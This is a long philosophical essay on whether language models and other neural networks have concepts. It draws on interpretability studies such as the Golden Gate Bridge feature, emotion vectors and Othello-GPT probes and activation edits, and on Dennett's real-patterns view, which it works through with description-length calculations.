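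Many current models process images as well as text, so Fisher's point about linguistic form no longer holds for them, although processing an image isn't the same as imagining one. The workspace study also contains something like the connection Shea describes. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width tracks the number of characters in each line. When it was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared among the most active directions, and swapping numbers there didn't affect where it broke the line. When it had to report the count, or give the first letter of the number, the count appeared among those directions, and swapping it changed the answer. The model could therefore use the count in general reasoning as well as in a narrow, automatic task.

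### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it as its main example of a concept in a network. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to phrases in several languages, such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

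When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has a functional counterpart of conceptual understanding, because one internal state unifies many descriptions of the bridge and affects the output. They add that training could give the feature the function of representing the bridge, so that applying the feature to anything else would be an error.

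This is a strong case on Fodor's account, since the feature is reliably linked to one thing and causes behaviour. The evidence that the feature supports inference is weaker. The reply did list some of the bridge's properties, but the model attributed them to itself, and the feature was set to ten times its maximum, a value that never occurs naturally. A more informative test would replace the feature's normal value with that of a feature for the Brooklyn Bridge, and check whether the model then changes the city, the colour and the year of opening. Evans's constraint raises a further difficulty, because the feature would presumably be active both for "the Golden Gate Bridge is longer than the Brooklyn Bridge" and for the reverse, so something else has to record which bridge is longer.

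Another reason for caution is that the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites large comparisons in which only a fraction of such features recurred after retraining, and concludes that much of this conceptual structure is specific to individual models. But the variation may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. If so, it casts more doubt on particular features than on whether models share concepts.

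### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

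The emotion vectors responded to more than emotion words. In one test, the researchers gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and raised only X, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. Activity along the vectors changed with the dose. To do this, the model must connect a number with a danger and the danger with an emotion, which is some evidence that the vectors have an inferential role.

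They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). Adding this vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

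This effect isn't clearly evidence of a concept. People can think about hostility without becoming hostile, so a state that directly changes preferences may work more like an emotion than like the concept of one. But the vector might make the model classify the activity as hostile and reject it for that reason, which would be a use of the concept. The change in preference would be the same in both cases. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply subjective experience.

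They also found that the vectors don't by themselves keep track of any particular character's emotions. Each vector is active wherever its emotion is relevant to the text. The model can still determine who feels what by attending to the vectors at earlier positions. So if it can think both that Anji fears Bryce and that Bryce fears Anji, this ability depends on more than the vector for "afraid".

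### Contradiction and paradox

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, is more cautious about the word "concept". The study asked a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statements were based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a square and a circle, or "This sentence is false". The model labelled 55.3% of the statements correctly and overused "paradox", applying it to 31 of the 32 paradoxes but also to half of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements.

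At layer 18, a linear probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). Lee kept all versions of a case on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a case from its training. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences scored at most 0.52. But every coherent statement was a control written to accompany a problematic one, so the probe may have detected some other difference between the two.

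Lee concludes that the model has a structure that tracks its treatment of incoherent language. Calling that structure a concept would require evidence that it generalises to new systems of rules, holds across subjects and models, and helps cause the model's judgements. An inferential-role theorist would also test it with negation. "P and not-P" is a contradiction, but "It is false that P and not-P" is true. A state that only registers strange wording would probably respond to both.

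### Abilities without a view of the inside

Ability views seem to make all this unnecessary, since a researcher could just test what the network can do. A network may need a much wider range of tests than a person, though, because tests of people rely on an assumption that may not hold for networks. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), we trust someone who defines a haiku correctly because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and people with those misunderstandings would rarely get the definition right. A network might misunderstand haiku in a way no person does, so that it defines the form perfectly but fails to recognise an example.

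*The Grounding Gap* (2026) shows how much the choice of task matters. When 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts such as justice, no model's answers correlated above 0.38 with people's, while people's answers correlated above 0.9 with each other's. The models relied too much on word associations and mentioned emotions and internal states too rarely. But when they rated how strongly each concept was connected with such experiences, they came much closer to people. A model may therefore have information about which experiences matter to a concept without using it when generating text freely. This doesn't settle whether the model has the concept of justice, because two people can share that concept and associate quite different things with it.

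### The argument that outputs have no meaning

Some philosophers think no result of this kind could make a model's words meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", while everyone else can see that it's a baseball bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she meant by "bat" depended on her intention and not on the most natural interpretation.

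The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and that a thought containing one of them explains what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have anything similar, partly because the token "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning it has. But only the starting vector is the same, and later activations at "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. They also argue that Sita consults her beliefs to answer a question, while a model only computes which tokens tend to occur together. The spider experiment suggests that this contrast is too sharp, since a state for an unmentioned animal explained the model's answer.

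Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection is harder to answer. Any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, so a difference between two activations doesn't make one of them about mammals. Mandelkern and Linzen had replied that a speaker can borrow a word's reference from the community, so even someone who knows of the mathematician Peano only through one false claim can refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that the speaker must intend to use the name as others do. If you hear about Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, you don't refer to the emperor when you call the aardvark "Napoleon".

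This argument is about what outputs mean, not whether the system producing them has concepts. A parrot's words might mean something in English even though the parrot has no concept, and a network might have a concept without intending to communicate anything. Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) also separates inferential from referential meaning, so a model's states could have the right inferential roles even if its words don't refer.

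### Whether possession comes in degrees

One reply to the sceptics is that a network can have a concept to some degree. Beckmann and Queloz propose something similar, though their three tiers rank kinds of understanding and don't measure how fully a model has any one concept. At the lowest tier, a feature connects different descriptions of one thing. At the second, the model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the top, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact principle that covers them. A single model can work at different tiers in different tasks, and can also rely on memorised text.

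A single scale would also hide what matters most, which is the particular abilities a network has. In people, the abilities to recognise something, reason about it and think of it in new combinations usually develop together, so it rarely matters which of them we mean by "having the concept". A 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. One network might recombine a state freely but draw few conclusions from it, while another does the reverse, and saying that concepts come in degrees doesn't settle which network has more of the concept.

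The reply also fits some theories of concepts better than others. Someone who thinks concepts are abilities can easily accept it, because abilities can be partial. On Fodor's atomism, either the network has a symbol with the right link to the world or it doesn't, and learning more about plural nouns wouldn't give it any more of the concept.

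## Judging by Dennett's real patterns instead

Researchers use probes, interventions and theories of content to look for a state inside the network that carries the concept. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that people can have beliefs without any internal state that carries them, because a belief is a pattern in what a person does. The argument extends to networks and concepts. On this view, a network has the concept of plural number if attributing that concept to it gives us a short and reliable way to predict what it does.

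Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, whereas many philosophers thought that beliefs must either exist, like viruses, or not exist, like banshees. A centre of gravity is a point that we calculate. There doesn't have to be any matter there, but the point helps us predict how an object will move. We could define the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock Dennett ever lost just as precisely, but it wouldn't help us predict anything. Centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they are useful for prediction.

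### Bars in the noise

Dennett begins with six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars. The program also reversed dots at random, 1% of them in one picture, 10% in another, 25% in two, 33% in one and 50% in the last. The bars are obvious at 1% and invisible at 50%.

To decide which pictures really contain bars, Dennett asks how many bits it takes to send each one. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. The pattern is real if describing the bars and then specifying the dots that don't fit takes fewer. Dennett takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defines a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself.

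How much the bars save depends on the noise. If a share e of the dots are exceptions, an efficient code needs about

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per dot to specify which ones they are. For 900 dots this gives the following totals.

| Exceptions (%) | Bits to specify them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73 |
| 10 | 422 |
| 25 | 730 |
| 33 | 823 |
| 50 | 900 |

Describing the bars adds perhaps a few dozen bits. At 33% noise, describing the bars and the exceptions still takes slightly fewer bits than the full list. At 50%, the exceptions alone take as many bits as the full list, so the bars are no longer a real pattern in the picture, even though the same program made it.

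A pattern can be real without anyone noticing it. If we converted the dots to hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, hardly anyone would spot the bars, because groups of four don't line up with groups of ten. The noise has a hidden pattern too, because it came from a pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output only looks random. Anyone who had that program could describe even the last picture briefly, though not as bars.

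Two people can also find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on what the next dot will be. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both get rich, so if Brown claims to have found the real pattern, Jones can reply that betting on an illusion wouldn't have made any money.

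### From gliders to beliefs

Dennett's next example is John Conway's Game of Life, which has a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

This rule determines everything that happens, but there are shorter ways to predict much of it. A figure of five cells called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Another figure, an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then return to its own shape. Someone who knows this can predict what will happen without calculating each cell, though there is a small risk that stray cells will interfere.

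One could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such figures. By one estimate, a version that could also reproduce itself would need about ten trillion cells and, at a millimetre per cell, a screen three kilometres wide. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess. Someone who realised it was playing chess could predict its next state by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett calls this method, which treats the machine as having goals and information, the intentional stance.

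We take the same stance towards people. If someone throws a brick at you, anyone can predict that you will duck, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick through your eyes and nerves. Dennett concludes that beliefs and desires are as real as gliders.

Fodor agreed that we can predict behaviour well by attributing beliefs, but thought this could work only because the brain contains matching structures. Behaviour would then resemble the pictures of bars that a program made by drawing perfect bars and adding noise. Dennett shows that almost the reverse process can produce a similar result. Another program scattered black dots most densely around five centres. It then repeatedly picked a narrow strip three dots high and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although the program had not started with any. In the same way, evolution and learning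 could produce orderly behaviour from many small processes. A rule of thought need not exist as a formula in the brain, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

This makes the view deflationary, in that it requires less than the question seemed to. A network has the concept of plural number if attributing the concept to it improves predictions of its behavior enough to justify the added complexity. No single neuron, direction or region has to represent the concept, so failing to find a plural direction is not in itself evidence that the network lacks it.

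### Counting bits for a network

The test can be made numerical. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, writes the total length of a description as

total = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe a model and L(D | M) is the number that specify the data once we have the model. Description-length probing uses a similar sum, but its data are a researcher's labels. Here the data are the network's outputs, and the model is the claim that the network has a certain concept.

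Suppose that a network has chosen between "are" and "is" 10,000 times, and chose each equally often. Listing the choices takes 10,000 bits. If it takes 500 bits to attribute the concept of plural number to the network and explain how this affects its verbs, and the resulting predictions are wrong 5% of the time, the total is

500 + 10,000 × H(0.05) ≈ 500 + 2,860 = 3,360 bits

The attribution saves about two thirds of the list. If its predictions were wrong 40% of the time, the total would be

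500 + 10,000 × H(0.40) ≈ 500 + 9,710 = 10,210 bits

and we would do better to list the verbs. The attribution breaks even at an error rate of about 37%.

Merely passing this test is therefore weak evidence. An attribution that is wrong 35% of the time still saves about 160 bits, but few people would say on that basis that the network has the concept. The threshold also depends on what other codes are available. If 90% of the verbs were "is", a code that used only this fact would need about 4,690 bits, and the attribution would have to use fewer bits than that, instead of fewer than 10,000.

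The figure of 500 bits also depends on the recipient already having the texts and knowing enough English to tell which subjects are plural. If we had to include a grammar, and the total rose to 50,000 bits, then at an error rate of 5% the attribution would save more bits than it takes to state only after about 70,000 outputs. A language model can produce any number of outputs, but the verdict can still change with the amount of data.

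We can use the same calculation to distinguish having a concept from following a narrow rule. Suppose that separate rules for a network's verbs, its pronouns and its answers to questions about number take 500 bits each, or 1,500 in all. If attributing the concept of plural number takes 800 bits and predicts all three as well as the separate rules do, it saves 700 bits. If the concept helps only with verbs, attributing just the rule for verbs would save 300 bits. This test is the real-patterns counterpart of Shea's requirement that a concept serve many tasks, but it doesn't require a single inner state to underlie them all.

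### The text, the activations and the behaviour

A claim that plural number is a real pattern "in a language model" could concern three sets of data.

One place to look for a real pattern is the text. Plural subjects in English usually have plural verbs, so a grammar that includes grammatical number can shorten the description of a large collection of sentences. This was true before anyone trained a network, so it doesn't show that a network has the concept of number.

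A concept can be a real pattern in a network's activations without being one in its behaviour. The small network described earlier stores the topic t but never reads it. Suppose that number and topic vary independently, and that we record whether t is +1 or −1 after each of 10,000 texts. The description "t is +1 for cooking and −1 for sport" predicts every value, so 500 bits can replace the 10,000 bits of the record. But if we use the topic to predict the network's verbs, we are wrong half the time. Correcting the errors takes another 10,000 bits, for a total of 10,500, which is more than we need to list the verbs directly.

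Even a perfect probe may account for very little of what is in an activation. An activation of 512 numbers at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bits to list. Knowing whether the subject is plural can shorten the best possible description of the activation by at most one bit on average. Over many activations, the bits saved can still exceed the bits needed to describe the plural direction, so the pattern would be real, but nearly all of the data would remain to be described.

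The opposite can happen when a network spreads a concept over many mechanisms. Suppose a network handles agreement with twenty mechanisms at different layers and positions. Each deals with 5% of the texts, such as those with plural nouns for people or those with a clause between subject and verb, and its state in all other texts is unrelated to the subject's number. Attributing "plural" to any one of these states gives the right value in that 5% and is a guess in the rest, so it is wrong 47.5% of the time. But if the twenty mechanisms together produce the right verb in 95% of texts, the attribution works well for the whole network.

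| Concept | Bits for 10,000 values of one inner state | Bits for 10,000 verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, stored but unused | 500 | 10,500 |
| Number, spread over twenty mechanisms | 10,480 | 3,360 |

Describing the twenty mechanisms separately would take 10,000 bits, at 500 bits each, not counting exceptions. Attributing the concept to the whole network is shorter because it leaves out the mechanisms.

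The final activation is an exception, since whatever a linear probe decodes there is already a fact about the network's behaviour.

### A debate about grammar

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, apply Dennett's view to the structures that linguists describe. In their tests of subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 gave the grammatical verb a relatively higher probability in all but a few cases, so its behaviour looks as if it follows a rule. They expect the processes behind this behaviour to be messy and match categories such as "grammatical subject" only loosely. Some people would conclude that linguists were wrong about grammatical subjects and that we should describe the messy processes instead.

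Futrell and Mahowald think this would be a mistake, and use an example from Dennett to explain why. In the example, aliens use atomic physics to predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop. Their prediction is correct, but they miss a much shorter explanation, that a person wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. An account of subject-verb agreement that described every circuit but never mentioned subjects would likewise miss the shorter explanation.

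They also use compression to explain why language models work. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever. Someone who notices this can work out that the millionth decimal is a 4 without calculating the ones before it. Training a network to predict text rewards it for finding regularities of this kind, including grammar.

Two commentaries published with the article question what this establishes. Nefdt and Ladyman, in *The language of real patterns*, ask whether the patterns are in what people say and write or in how they think. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky want to explain how people think, while engineers built language models to predict what people say and write. Nefdt and Ladyman also argue that the comparison with the Game of Life may support the opposite conclusion. In the Game of Life, complicated figures emerge from a simple rule, whereas Futrell and Mahowald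 describe a simple grammar emerging from a complicated network. If language were like the Game of Life, grammar might be the underlying rule rather than a pattern that emerges from something messier.

In the other commentary, *Keeping it real*, Millière accepts that grammar is a real pattern but thinks the term is too broad, since many stable statistical regularities would also qualify. A theory of grammar is usually a claim about an algorithm, the steps by which a system builds and changes structured representations. Millière proposes treating algorithms as a special class of real patterns and testing for them with causal abstraction, in which researchers swap activations to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Because flexible enough alignment maps can fit any network to any algorithm, he would allow only fairly simple maps and require them to work on new kinds of input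 and new interventions.

Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. The processes behind beliefs are known to be complicated. Most people also believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to them is still useful for predicting what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald welcome Millière's experiments but are less confident that they will identify one clean algorithm. Brains don't contain exact circuits for grammar either, and an interpretability method that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there.

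This is a good answer to the Game of Life point, because Dennett's test requires only that the higher-level description be shorter, however simple or complicated the lower level is. It is a less complete answer to the question of where the patterns are. Futrell and Mahowald describe linguistic theory as an account of observable linguistic behaviour, but their argument about compression starts from regularities in text. A network that predicts text well will reproduce many of these regularities, but that doesn't determine how its activations encode them. The network with twenty mechanisms would pass Futrell and Mahowald's test and could fail Millière's, if the proposed algorithm had a single variable for the subject's number. Futrell and Mahowald would then disagree with Millière about little except which result should count as having the structure.

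### Whether the standard is too low

Anyone can divide a dataset into pattern and noise in endless ways, and many of these divisions save a few bits. For example, "the network assigns a higher probability to 'is' after texts that contain 'the'" might save a few. If every such description picks out something real, calling a concept a real pattern tells us little about it.

Dennett can accept that there are many real patterns and add that we should prefer those that save the most. But the savings depend on the description language. "Exactly one of plural and past" is longer than "past" because English has no word for it, and someone could invent one. This problem has a partial mathematical solution. If two description languages can each express any computation, a program of fixed length can translate between them. Lengths in one language can therefore exceed those in the other by at most the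 length of that program, which matters less as the data grow. For a few thousand outputs, however, the choice of language could decide the result.

Other philosophers have set a stricter standard. Millhouse (2021) asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern, and argues that a short program can do this if the system instantiates the pattern well. A scheme that assigned a meaning to each activation separately wouldn't qualify, because it would need a program about as long as the list of activations.

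Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, requires a real pattern to be indispensable to projectible generalisations, meaning ones that continue to hold in new cases. Scientists also expect a real thing to show up in more than one kind of data. They accepted atoms when quite different methods gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. Gliders don't meet this condition, because only the grid can be observed. For a network, we could require that the attribution of plural number work for verbs, pronouns and answers, and for kinds of sentence that nobody used to develop it. The description about texts that contain "the" would probably fail this test at once.

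### Whether it depends on the observer

Jones's and Brown's descriptions of a network could also have about the same total length. Suppose Jones's takes 500 bits and is wrong 10% of the time, while Brown's takes 2,325 bits and is wrong 5% of the time. For 10,000 outputs, each description plus the corrections for its errors takes about 5,190 bits. Which description is better then depends on whether the person using it cares more about avoiding errors or saving effort.

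This makes the choice of description depend on the observer, but not the amount of compression. Gładziejewski likewise treats how far a description compresses the data as a mathematical fact, while people's goals and limitations determine how much accuracy they will give up for a description that is easier to use. Preferring a useless attribution doesn't make it compress the data. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. Nobody has become rich by betting on these patterns, although some people have by selling them to others.

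Dennett accepts a more troubling kind of dependence. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions usually agree, but when they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and each treats their own failures as noise. They could even disagree about whether she will take her own life. If both interpretations are equally short and reliable in the long run, Dennett thinks no deeper fact determines which one gives Ella's real beliefs. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for example if Jones has to keep lengthening the description with strange new beliefs to explain away its failures.

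For networks, this indeterminacy affects what counts as a mistake. Dennett says that when two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, there is no fact about who is right. His view therefore leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. We can say that a network detects plurals and is wrong about "bus", or that it correctly detects "plural or 'bus'". Each description is the rule for plurals plus a short clause about "bus", so the two are about equally long and predict the same verbs.

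### Lookup tables

A machine could find each text in an enormous table and print the verb stored beside it. If the table is correct, attributing the concept of plural number to the machine compresses its outputs as well as attributing it to a network compresses the network's. But most people would deny that the machine has the concept.

Dennett explains in a footnote why a picture of 900 dots can't be described very briefly just by naming it "F". The sender and the recipient would need a name for every possible picture, and most of these names would have to be about 900 bits long. A list of names is therefore a poor description, and so is a table of verbs. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a good description of the table's outputs still exists.

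A better reply is that no such machine could exist. With Pythia-70M's vocabulary, a table of every possible five-token text would need about 3 × 10²³ rows, and the model has only about 70 million weights. A smaller table would fail on texts it didn't contain, so the attribution wouldn't be projectible. If a system gives the right verb for a wide range of new sentences, it must be using a more compact method than looking them up. That is good evidence about actual networks, though it doesn't settle what we should say about the imaginary table.

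A defender of real patterns could say that the table behaves as if it had the concept, and that this is all we mean by saying it has one. Or the defender could require the system itself to be much smaller than a list of what it does. Trained language models seem to meet this requirement, since Gładziejewski describes them as heavily compressed versions of their training text. But a defender who adds this condition concedes that we have to know something about the inside of a system, and not only its behaviour, before we can say that it has a concept.

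### Causes without a vehicle

Dennett argues that a pattern can cause behaviour even if it only summarises behaviour. His example is a restaurant that puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it. What readers take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does, and a restaurant owner could confirm this by varying each. Dennett counts this as discovering a cause, although nobody has examined a brain.

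We can do the same with a network by editing its input. If changing "key" to "keys" switches the verb in thousands of different sentences, the subject's number affects what the network does. This evidence doesn't depend on finding a direction, and the edit can't mislead us by activating a dormant pathway, because the network processes ordinary text in the ordinary way.

The editing is essential because prediction without it can mislead. Suppose again that topic and number agree in 90% of texts and the small network ignores the topic. The description "plural verbs for cooking, singular verbs for sport" is wrong 10% of the time, so it takes 5,190 bits instead of 10,000 and counts as a real pattern. But if we change a text's topic but keep the number of its subject, the verb stays the same. An attribution should therefore have to predict the network's outputs for edited texts as well as natural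 ones. Ladyman's version of the view requires something like this, because a projectible generalisation must support conclusions about what would happen if things were different.

Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is a misleading model of causes. The computer running the game produces each new state, and its details are irrelevant to the pattern. Gliders don't cause anything, whereas living things depend on physical and chemical mechanisms to survive. Anyone who wants to repair a network's errors or monitor it for a particular concept also needs to know about its mechanisms, because an attribution that works only at the level of behaviour doesn't show which weights to change or which activations to watch.

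### Where consumer semantics disagrees

According to consumer semantics, a state's content is whatever explained its consumer's past success. This view often agrees with the real-patterns view, but the two differ in the cases that are hardest to judge.

| Case | Real patterns in behaviour | Consumer semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, stored but never read | The network doesn't have the concept | The state has no content for the network |
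| Number, spread over twenty mechanisms | The network has the concept | Each state has its own, perhaps narrower, content |
| "Bus" treated as plural | Nothing settles whether this is a mistake | A mistake, if plural subjects explained past success |
| Random numbers that happen to match a trained network's weights | Same verdict as for the trained network | The states have no content |
| A state that matters in one output out of a thousand | The attribution may not earn its cost | The state has content if it helped on those occasions |

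The real-patterns verdict is more natural for the random numbers. Two files with the same contents will always produce the same outputs, so it would be odd if we could justifiably use a concept to predict one but not the other.

Consumer semantics does better with "bus", since people who study a network's failures need to be able to call some of its states wrong. A supporter of real patterns could borrow a standard from elsewhere, such as the rules of English, and call the verb after "bus" a mistake. But the verb would be a grammatical mistake whatever the network represents, so this wouldn't show that the network had misclassified the subject.

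The two views also differ on rare but important concepts. Suppose a network has a state for danger that changes only 10 of its 10,000 outputs. If each output is a choice between two equally likely words, attributing the concept to the network can save about 10 bits at most, but the attribution takes 500 bits to state. By Dennett's test, we should treat those ten outputs as noise. On Millikan's theory, the state could still stand for danger, as the beaver's slap does. With a million outputs at the same rate, 1,000 would depend on the state, and the attribution could save more bits than it takes to state. A researcher who relies on real patterns should therefore collect many examples of the situations that matter most, because a random sample of outputs may contain too few to reveal the concept.

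## One case judged from probe to verdict: Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training data didn't include the rules or a picture of the board, but researchers can work out the exact board position from any list. That makes it an unusually clean case for judging whether a network has a concept.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black for one and white for the other, on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Four discs start in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on, and each has its own token, such as "A4".

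In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Both had eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first network and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one.

They also removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a new network on random games with the other three. When tested on the full range of games, it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. *Representation in large language models* treats this as evidence against a look-up table. The result rules out a table of whole games, but not a large set of rules that each cover a few squares, because a network could learn such rules from games with other openings.

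### Choosing the labels

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to as little as 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

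In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, because the network predicts moves for Black and White in turn.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common label for that square at that move) | black, white, empty | 61.8 |
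| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The 75% is about what a linear probe would score if it could tell which squares were empty and guessed the colours of the rest. About 53% of squares are empty, and guessing would get half of the remaining 47% right, for a total of 76.5%.

To see why the colours were so hard to decode, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black, is then

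c = m · p

and no weighted sum of m and p equals their product. A disc is white when exactly one of "mine" and "Black is to move" applies, so "white" has the same form as the contrived concept "exactly one of plural and past". Here the contrived concept was the one that people use. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

The first linear probe therefore failed because of the concept the researchers chose. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The failure showed only that the network had no linear code for black and white, so it could still have had one for the board in other terms.

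*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the possibility that a successful probe computes the board state itself, by reading the list of moves from the activations and applying rules of Othello that it learned from its training labels. This was a reasonable worry about probes with a hidden layer, but a linear probe is too simple to work out which discs have been flipped over the course of a game.

The next step is to ask how much of the score a simpler method could match. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe's score against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

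share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 100%, since the moves determine the board. With 61.8% as the floor, the linear probe recovers 35% of the available range for the labels black and white, and 99% for "mine" and "yours". A stricter floor would be the accuracy of a rule that assigns each square to whoever played on it, without accounting for later flips. Some attention heads in the network's first layer attend only to one player's moves, which would supply much of the information required to apply this rule. This may be why the linear probe already scored 90.9% at the earliest point Nanda and colleagues tested.

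The finding extends to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### Editing the board

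To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the state of one square in the activations and checked whether the predicted moves suited the altered board. They adjusted each activation x step by step until their probe read the new board:

x′ = x − α ∂loss/∂x

Li and colleagues edited the network's activations by gradient descent, using a loss that measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with one square changed. They made these edits at the last position, from the fourth layer onward. Half of their 2,000 test cases used boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues instead added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for the changed square to the activations at every layer.

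If the altered board had N legal moves, both teams took the network's N most probable moves and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
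| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Every illegal move on the list replaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means the predictions were perfect in at least 95% of cases.

The last column shows only that the original predictions were wrong for the altered board, so it is a weaker control than adding random directions. But a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce exactly the right set of legal moves. The unembedding alone can't explain the effect either. A vector added there shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every board, but the moves that become legal when a disc flips depend on the discs around it, so some later layer must combine the edited square with the others.

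Editing several layers makes the result harder to interpret. In an example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's real colour, presumably because the original moves were still available at earlier positions. The change lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that several layers write to and read from, and notes that editing a single layer still had some effect. The experiments show that the board state controls the moves when researchers maintain it across layers, but they don't show how much the state in any one layer contributes.

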